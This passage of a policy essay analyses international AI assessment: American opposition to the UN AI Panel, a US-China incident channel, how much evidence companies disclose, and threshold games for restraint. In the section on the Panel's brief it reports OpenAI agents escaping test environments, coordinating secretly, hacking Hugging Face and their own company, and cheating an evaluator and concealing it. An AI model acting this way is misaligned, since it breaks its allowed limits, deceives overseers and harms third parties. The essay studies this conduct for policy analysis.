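China only partly fits this comparison. It has leading AI companies, and inspection or licensing would burden it far more than most G77 countries, yet it supports the UN Panel. One explanation is that China expects more influence over what follows if it happens at the UN rather than in smaller groups led by Western countries. Companies can also see their interests differently from their own government. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, but the US government stayed away. CSIS thinks the companies saw a chance to improve their reputations and find new business.

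Countries like State B greatly outnumber those like State A in the General Assembly. If an assessment found serious dangers, they could call for inspections or licences that would apply almost entirely to other countries' companies. State A's government may therefore worry, as Lodge did in 1958, less about the assessment than about what other states will demand after reading it.

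## Why the United States and a few others object

The United States helped create the UN's radiation committee and the IPCC. But between September 2025 and September 2026, it rejected global governance of AI, ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC and IPBES, withheld support from the AI Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel. Its delegate at that vote gave sovereignty as a reason.

### The American record

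The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025, so no government insisted on a vote. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this as a sign of broad support; Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations. The United States let the resolution pass, although it had published its objections to international AI bodies a month earlier in its AI Action Plan. In the plan, the Trump administration offered to work with "likeminded nations" but complained that many international efforts promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. It also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

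On 24 September 2025, four weeks after the resolution, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised these objections at the Security Council. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that the American delegation criticised the UN's role and opposed centralised governance of AI, while many heads of state asked for more cooperation. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech and interpreted it to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy.

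On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. Withdrawal means the government stops sending delegates and money. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations may nominate authors, but their government gives up its say over the summaries.

The second full AI Safety Report came out on 3 February without American backing. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. The Commerce Department, which had supported the 2025 edition, did not respond when a reporter asked about the decision.

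Nine days later, the General Assembly met to appoint the UN Panel's 40 members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote, which it lost by 117 to 2. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations. She called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) adds the complaints that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies that deal with AI and that the UN had not chosen the members transparently.

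At the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February, Kratsios accused forums such as the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also argued that policies focused on safety and speculative risks protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

The United States still attended the first Global Dialogue in July, but only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

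On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. The heads of two leading American companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, disagreed with him and asked the Council for international safeguards. Amodei wanted common standards for testing models, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. Those companies might benefit from rules that also restrained their competitors, but their testimony shows that the government's objection does not simply reflect the industry's view.

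Trump repeated the objection in November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. He promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

### Ukraine, Paraguay and Tunisia

Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose him without also opposing the other 39. Ukraine did not share the American objection, and it had joined the statement by Cyprus, on behalf of the European Union and others, welcoming the Panel.

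The UN's account of the meeting gives no explanation from Paraguay, which voted against, or from Tunisia, which abstained. Paraguay has no leading AI company that a critical report could embarrass. It may have agreed with the American argument or wanted to support the United States.

### What "sovereignty" could mean

Lovelace's objection is weak if taken literally, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and must not prescribe policy under its mandate. Her argument about the UN's core missions also fits poorly with later events. In September 2026, France brought AI to the Security Council as a matter of peace and security, because the technology makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Kratsios took part in that discussion but opposed any move towards governance there too.

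More likely, American officials expect assessment to lead to rules, as Kratsios's word "drift" implies. The Panel's supporters have given them some reason to expect this. After the vote in February, Spain's delegate said that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77, recalled the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks". Opening the Global Dialogue in July, Secretary-General Guterres called for a global system to govern AI. They plainly hoped that governments would build such a system, though none of them claimed that the Panel could impose one.

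The histories of the radiation committee and the IPCC also give the United States reason to expect demands for rules. Washington could refuse to sign any treaty on AI, but it could not so easily stop other governments from citing the Panel in laws that would apply to American companies selling in their countries. The administration already objects to such laws. In April 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told an audience in Brussels that European rules were driving American companies away, Nextgov reports.

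The Panel's co-chairs have tried to keep assessment and policy apart. According to Tanner and colleagues, they declined to make recommendations when they presented the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence. However, the report itself described one change in regulation as the most urgent, which makes their restraint less reassuring.

Fear of rules does not fully explain why the United States stopped supporting the AI Safety Report. The report is further from any lawmaking body than the UN Panel is. It had no more authority in 2026 than in 2025, and Bengio had the final say over the text of both editions. The most obvious difference between the two editions is the American government in office while they were written. The 2025 edition appeared nine days after Trump took office, so American experts and officials had done nearly all their work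 on it under President Biden.

The administration may have objected to how the AI Safety Report frames the subject. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios welcomed the change of name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" and criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The report's 2026 edition had dropped environmental effects and bias, which should have pleased him, but it concentrated even more on the dangers of the most capable models. A government that wanted to replace fear with hope would probably have been uncomfortable endorsing it.

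But a wish to control the framing does not explain why the United States withdrew from the IPCC. During Trump's first term, the country stayed in the panel even when it refused to "welcome" one of the panel's reports. By leaving, the second Trump administration gave up much more control over wording than it ever had over the AI Safety Report.

Lovelace's remark about authoritarian regimes suggests a different concern, that the Panel would give standing to America's rivals. China has two members, the computer scientist Wang Jian and Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. But the United States also has two, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. China and Russia together have three of the 40 members, including Neznamov, which is too few to control what the Panel writes.

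Guterres answered the complaint about secrecy by saying that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates. This answer is incomplete, because one of the three, the UN's digital technology office, now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and because an internal UN review does not show outsiders why one candidate succeeded and another failed. Lovelace had a point about transparency, but it supports publishing more about the selection and the members' interests, which critics who support an international panel have also proposed.

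China will probably have more influence among the governments that discuss the Panel's findings than among the scientists who write them. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. China is also building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. If the United States wants to limit China's standing, refusing to support the UN Panel may instead raise it, because China is left as the only leading AI power that supports the UN's work.

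The vote may also have had little to do with AI. It came five weeks after Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organisations, and an administration leaving so many bodies was unlikely to welcome a new one. But it has not abandoned international organisations altogether. At the same meeting in February, the General Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which investigates how UN agencies are run.

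In December 2025 the administration also launched its own international group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of computer chips, AI equipment and rare minerals. By the end of June 2026 the group's declaration had 24 signatories, and the United States and 34 other countries had signed a separate statement in favour of AI-driven growth. At the June meeting, Helberg explained what he called "innovation sovereignty", saying that the real measure of sovereignty was the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

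Helberg's definition makes Lovelace's objection easier to understand, although he was not discussing the UN Panel. A report without authority cannot reduce sovereignty in the sense of legal independence, but it can threaten sovereignty in the sense of staying at the front of a technological race if it persuades other governments, or American voters, that the race should slow down.

None of these interpretations explains every American decision. The administration's conduct best fits that of a government that prefers to cooperate when it chooses the partners and the subject. It has rejected or left bodies where a majority of governments, or a scientist it did not appoint, makes those choices.

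### The arrangement with China on AI incidents

While the United States was rejecting global governance of AI, it was negotiating with China about AI risks. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States on 23 September, the day Kratsios warned the Security Council about drifting towards global governance.

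On 26 September, both governments announced that the visit had led to an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found the White House's version unclear about which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The White House also said that both countries would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

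Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since added to the terms. On 10 November he described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The table lists what the two sides have made public.

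| Subject | Announced terms | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Whether the talks will lead to any commitments |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| Testing | An expected exchange of best practices for testing models before release | How much detail each side will share |
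| Military use | Human involvement in any major military operation, according to Bessent | What counts as major, and how either side could check |

In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China's Foreign Ministry said that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control and that Trump had called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The evidence for the military understanding is therefore mainly Bessent's own statement.

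On paper, this channel for reporting AI incidents requires more of the United States than the UN Panel does. By reporting an incident, the United States may reveal a weakness in its companies' systems to its main competitor. The Panel requires no such disclosure. If American officials were mainly worried about losing control over information, they would have had more reason to refuse the channel than the Panel.

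The arrangement offers the United States advantages that the Panel does not. China has to make the same promises, so the United States may learn about Chinese failures that it could not discover from published research. The two governments can also keep their exchanges private, whereas the Panel publishes its findings for 193 governments and anyone else to use. No other country can vote on the agenda or demand action as a result of the talks.

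But the vague terms limit the comparison. If a government can decide for itself what counts as a serious incident, it can choose to report nothing. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The channel might constrain the United States as little as an assessment would.

Even so, the arrangement suggests that the administration does not reject all international cooperation on AI. Helberg said at the start of June that it was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. The deal with China follows the same pattern, although it involves a rival rather than the "likeminded nations" referred to in the AI Action Plan.

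### Is assessment still cheap if the leading AI state refuses it?

In these statements, American officials named no decision that the Panel would take from them and no information that they would have to hand over. The American refusal therefore does not show that an assessment limits a state's freedom to decide or exposes its secrets. The refusal has, however, hurt American standing, and the damage has grown since the vote.

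In September 2026, as the General Assembly was opening, the Panel published its brief on OpenAI agents that had bypassed their controls. In July the agents had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation describes the brief as part of the background to the Security Council's meeting that month. An American company's failure had become material for diplomatic discussion, as American nuclear tests had in the 1950s.

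The United States voted against the Panel, but the Panel can still write about American companies without American permission, and the Assembly appointed the Panel's American members over their own government's objection. A state cannot keep itself out of an assessment based on public evidence by rejecting it. Its rejection can make the findings look less like a shared view, which may be what the administration wanted, but it also leaves other governments to decide how to respond to them.

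Accepting the Panel would therefore have added almost no burden, but the United States still refused. A low burden is evidently not enough to win a government's support if it sees little benefit or objects to the institution on principle. The United States has less to learn from a review of published research than most countries do. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and a federal AI centre has testing agreements with five leading companies.

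Governments can refuse to support an assessment as easily as they can accept it, because the body behind it has no authority and nobody can penalise them for withdrawing. American support for the AI Safety Report could therefore disappear within a year of a change of president, and a later administration could restore it just as quickly. This makes support for an assessment a poor guide to what a government will do over the several years it takes to negotiate a treaty or develop a body of regulation.

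American objections would have done far more harm to a body that depended on American cooperation. International inspectors, for example, could not enter American data centres without Washington's consent. The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report needed no such consent, and both came out in 2026 without American support.

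## What the panels cannot see

Both AI assessments could go ahead without American consent because they rely on what companies and governments choose to release. A few companies hold much of the newest evidence about AI, so an assessment that requires no access to unreleased evidence places little burden on states but can miss some of what governments most need to know.

### What the assessments can use

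Both assessments review published research and what companies disclose, such as technical documents for new models and reports on risks and incidents. They can also accept information that companies volunteer. Four UN Panel members work for large technology companies and may know about models the public has never seen, but their employers decide what they may disclose.

| Information | Can the assessments use it? | Who controls access |
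|---|---|---|
| Published research | Yes | Nobody, once it is public |
| Company reports on models, risks and incidents | Yes | The company, which chooses what to publish |
| Voluntary submissions | Yes, if someone offers them | The company or government that offers them |
| Internal test results | Only if the company releases them | The company |
| Unreleased models | No right to examine them | The company |
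| Classified findings | No right to see them | The government that holds them |

Some governments have information that the assessments lack. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question and answer in the British Parliament, confirms that the UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their release. The institute also employs most of the AI Safety Report's secretariat, but readers of the interim report could learn what its testers found in private only if someone published it.

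### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" is a choice between regulating AI early, perhaps needlessly or against the wrong danger, and waiting so long for proof that the harm has already happened. The United Nations' *AI explained* adds that by the time policymakers have enough reliable data, the technology may already have changed.

A simplified calculation shows where better evidence would help. Suppose a needless rule would cost a country $1 billion and acting too late would cost it $9 billion. Ignoring the cost of a necessary rule, the government should act if it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely to be real. More generally, if C is the cost of a needless rule and D the cost of acting too late, it should act when the probability is above C/(C + D). If its advisers' estimates run from 2% to 40%, the government cannot tell whether the probability is above the threshold, and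 an assessment that narrowed the range would be very useful. But the assessment takes time, and the danger may grow while the government waits for it.

The dilemma is only partly a matter of waiting for science to catch up, though people often describe it that way. Nobody has yet observed how systems much more capable than today's will behave, but some of the evidence already exists in companies' records. An assessment without access to those records has to wait until the companies publish the evidence. Governments could shorten that wait, even if research will take time whatever they do.

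### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies had already made the incident public. According to the brief's web page, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had bypassed restrictions between May and July, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps.

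The Panel's sources were disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Most of the dates in this table come from the METR investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July | Agents bypass controls during training and tests at OpenAI |
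| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 29 July | The METR team arrives at OpenAI |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation, after OpenAI has disclosed the incident |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

The brief came out about ten weeks after the attack and less than four weeks after METR's investigation. That is very fast for an international body, but the Panel could not begin until the companies decided to share information.

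Much of the evidence also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The METR team spent six days at the company, which shared more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. With so much material, the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The team did not look into the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it did not check the company's report. The Panel's brief covers events from May to July, so it had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account for some of them.

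OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. Wijk and colleagues found that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they admitted that while drafting and editing they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew a strong conclusion from this evidence, summarised in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents, particularly as they become more capable. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried about how companies train agents, because training can give agents goals that nobody intended, and the agents may then break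 safety rules they recognise and hide what they have done.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It made no recommendations, but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Governments still have to supply their own probability for the calculation above.

Access to company records would not have filled that gap, because the experts who consider human extinction plausible and those who dismiss it as highly unlikely are arguing about systems that nobody has built yet. But access could have helped the Panel establish how often today's agents behave this way. The Panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,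 METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It could do this because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to take part in the pilot study that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The UN Panel could ask the companies for similar help but could not require it.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question why the Panel chose this incident. They think the brief makes an ordinary failure of security and corporate oversight look like a new kind of danger. The Panel probably chose it partly because few other incidents had such a detailed public record. A panel that relies on disclosure will tend to scrutinise the companies that disclose most, which gives the others a reason not to disclose.

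The three critics also argue that governments can act without a contested forecast of catastrophe, because corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to hold companies liable. This partly resolves the evidence dilemma, since a court can deal with a break-in that has already happened. But the Panel had pointed out that liability is hard to apply to advanced AI, partly because causation is difficult to prove and some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. Liability therefore works least well for the disasters that make waiting for evidence dangerous.

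### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access to another company, Anthropic, but could publish only part of what it learned. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and how the company used AI.

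They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the acceleration. This matters for the evidence dilemma because governments have less time to wait for proof if AI speeds up its own development.

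METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and its reason for removing this evidence was that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, but readers have to trust its judgement on what that evidence meant.

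The case that AI progress is accelerating is weaker on public evidence alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. An assessment based only on released models might well have missed or understated the trend. However, METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

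Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public text can differ from the private one. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

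The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Experts who cited only the public version in August would have repeated a defensible statement that left out this doubt.

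Access did not remove the uncertainty. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would have started some arguments and settled others, but it would also have let other experts take part.

Anthropic also controlled the terms of the review. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier and much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. METR had better terms for the later review because Anthropic offered them.

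### When China withheld data from the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar problem when it investigated the origins of COVID-19, except that a government controlled the evidence. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 and asked for raw data on the first known patients, but received mainly summaries. In their joint report, the team and its Chinese counterparts called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded that all hypotheses remained open and that the team had struggled to get raw data.

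The WHO then set up a standing group of scientific advisers on the origins of new pathogens. When the group reported in June 2025, China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The advisers thought the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals to people, but said they could neither properly investigate a laboratory accident nor rule one out.

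The missing data therefore affected one explanation more than the other. The advisers could study the animal explanation through published genetics and samples from the market, but they needed laboratory records to test the other one. AI assessments have the same weakness. Experts can use published research to learn a good deal about how released models affect schools or jobs, but to assess loss of control or the speed of AI research, they depend much more on information that companies keep private.

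In one respect, evidence about AI should be easier to get than evidence about COVID-19. China held the COVID-19 data, and no higher authority could order it to cooperate. AI companies are subject to national law, so a government could legally require them to share their evidence.

### What more access would cost

Using a trusted intermediary would require states to give up the least additional sovereignty. An outside evaluator sees a company's confidential information and publishes its conclusions, which an international assessment can then use, as the UN Panel used METR's investigation of OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic has therefore given a METR team access similar to an employee's. The state where the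 company is based gives up almost nothing, because the company consents and can choose an evaluator from its own country.

An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations is in a weak position to criticise them. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions might affect its future access. Letting the UN Panel choose the evaluator would reduce this dependence, but the United States would lose some control over who learned its companies' secrets.

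Governments could instead require companies to disclose test results and serious incidents to a national institute. British MPs took up this idea after the Hugging Face incident. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate. Another committee planned to question four leading companies on mandatory reporting and safety testing, according to the UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

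A national disclosure law gives the state information it lacked without reducing its sovereignty. The state gives up some sovereignty when the institute passes that information on. If each government chose what to share, as governments did with the fallout data they sent to the UN's radiation committee, it would give up little, but the UN Panel would see only a selection. If governments had to share everything, the Panel would have a much fuller picture, but a country with leading AI companies would in effect be reporting their failures to its rivals.

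Countries without such companies have a different problem, because the evidence they want is abroad. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the reason for not publishing the material did not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company. Congress has a much better chance than the Commons committee of compelling an American firm, but the United States has been the state least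 willing to support the UN Panel.

Confidential annexes would require the biggest concessions from states. The UN Panel's experts would read secret evidence, publish their conclusions and keep the details in an annex for governments. Some of these experts are from China and Russia, so the United States would have to trust citizens of rival states with information about its companies' most advanced models, and perhaps with intelligence. If the annex went to every UN member, Anthropic's worry about helping other developers would be much more serious. Restricting it to a few experts or governments would reduce the risk of leaks, but the other experts would have to endorse findings they could not check, and governments would no longer all have the same account of the problem.

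A smaller step would need no new authority. Like the WHO's advisers, the Panel could ask companies and governments for specific evidence and publish a list of what it did not receive. No one would have to reveal secrets, but a government that refused would have to explain itself in public and would lose some standing.

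## How a report without authority could change a government's choice

An assessment without authority can affect policy only by changing what people believe or what they can use in an argument. Those people may be the officials who make a decision, the rival governments they are watching, or the voters, journalists and judges who can cause the government political or legal trouble over it.

### Routes of influence

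Officials may change a policy because they learn something from a report. For example, a minister might require developers to monitor their models after release because the AI Safety Report had found tests before release less reliable. For this to happen, the finding must be new to her, she must believe it, and she must already want to prevent the harm. A government that knowingly accepts a danger to gain a military or commercial lead is unlikely to change its policy because experts describe the danger again.

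An assessment can also matter when it contains nothing new. Two rival governments may each think that advanced AI agents are hard to control without knowing that the other does too. Each may then suspect that the other's proposal for joint limits is a trick to slow it down. If both publicly accept the same account of the danger, each knows what the other believes and knows that the other knows this. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Common knowledge depends on governments endorsing the findings, as IPCC members do when they approve a summary. Neither AI assessment has that approval, so this effect is weak between the United States and China.

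People outside government can use an assessment too. An opposition party can ask why a minister has done nothing about a danger the government's own nominee helped to describe. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons explain how published ratings of countries create such pressure. Campaigners and businesses may press for a new law, ministers may fear for their reputations, and investors may take their money elsewhere. Officials may act before any of this happens because they expect bad publicity.

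Judges rarely have the knowledge to settle a scientific dispute. If someone sues a government for failing to prevent harm, an assessment can serve as evidence of what the government should have known at the time. Courts have used IPCC reports in this way. Domestic law then gives the assessment legal consequences that it could not have had on its own. Lawsuits and public campaigns both need some freedom to criticise the government, so neither is likely to have much effect in an authoritarian state.

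Finally, experts can carry an assessment into ministries. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what policy should achieve. Governments turn to such experts when they are unsure what to do, and may give them official posts. Haas found that the Mediterranean countries where marine scientists had gained influence in government adopted the strongest measures against pollution. The AI Safety Report already has such a channel, since several members of its advisory panel are government officials. But an epistemic community has to agree on the main points, and AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so a ministry can choose experts who suit its policy.

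### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, concluded that assessments influence people who regard them as salient, credible and legitimate. An assessment is salient if it bears on a decision someone faces and arrives in time. It is credible if that person thinks its claims are probably true. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their interests.

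All three depend on who is judging. The IPCC's next volume on mitigation will be equally credible in 2028 and 2029, but ministers at the 2028 stocktake would find it much more salient if it were available by then. Kelley and Simmons note that people would trust a Swiss index of economic competitiveness more than a Russian one, even if the numbers were identical.

Trying to make an assessment more credible may make it less legitimate, and vice versa. Including company researchers can make an AI assessment more credible to engineers but less legitimate to critics of the industry. Government approval may make a summary more legitimate to diplomats but less credible to scientists who remember what the delegates deleted.

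These distinctions help explain why the United States voted against the UN Panel. The American complaints about the UN's mandate and choice of members concerned legitimacy, so better evidence would not answer them. The Panel had not yet published anything whose credibility the United States could dispute.

### A game with a threshold

In some of the hardest decisions about AI, one government's restraint achieves little unless others also hold back. A simple game shows when a better assessment would help.

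Ten states can each hold back from a risky activity, such as training ever more capable models. A state loses 1 for each unit of restraint it provides. If the total falls short of a threshold, disaster follows and every state loses 3.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 10, and ten states each give 1 unit. A state that gives nothing saves 1, but the total drops to 9 and the state loses 3. No state gains by defecting, so the arrangement is stable without inspectors or penalties. The economist Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to climate agreements in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If avoiding a climate threshold is valuable enough, the fear of crossing it deters defection, as sanctions do in other treaties.

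Doing nothing is also stable. If the other nine states give nothing, the tenth would have to give 10 to avoid losing 3, so it should give nothing too. It should also give nothing if it expects the others to fall more than two units short of their combined share of 9, because it would then have to give more than 3 to reach the threshold. States therefore need confidence in each other as well as knowledge of the threshold. An assessment that they all accept can give them the same target, but it cannot guarantee that any of them will contribute its share.

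Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere from 5 to 15, with every value equally likely. To be safe, the states must provide 15 units, or 1.5 each. That is still worthwhile, because each gives up 1.5 to avoid losing 3. But the range is 10 units wide, so withholding one unit raises the chance of disaster by only 0.1. A state that does so saves 1 and adds 0.3 to its expected loss, so it is better off withholding. Every state can reason in the same way, so they all withhold and disaster becomes certain.

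If the range is *w* units wide, a state that withholds a unit loses 3/*w* on average. Restraint holds only if this loss is at least 1, so the range can be at most 3 units wide. The table shows what happens when a state withholds one unit from a total that would have been just enough for safety.

| Where the threshold may lie | Width of range | Added chance of disaster | Expected loss to the defector | Saving | Does restraint hold? |
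|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 9 to 11 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 8.5 to 11.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | Just |
| 8 to 12 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | No |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | No |

Scientists could therefore narrow the range from 10 units to 4 without changing what any state does. Narrowing it further, to 3, could then make restraint stable.

An assessment might also help without locating the threshold more precisely. The maximum width of 3 is the loss from disaster divided by the cost of a unit of restraint. Restraint could therefore hold even with a range from 5 to 15 if experts convinced every state that it would lose 10 instead of 3 in a disaster, or if they found a way to provide each unit of restraint for 0.3 instead of 1. Reviewing evidence on cheap safeguards could thus do as much for cooperation as studying exactly where the threshold lies.

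### The threshold in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this theory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played for real money in 40 groups of ten, and the researchers did not tell them that the game represented climate change.

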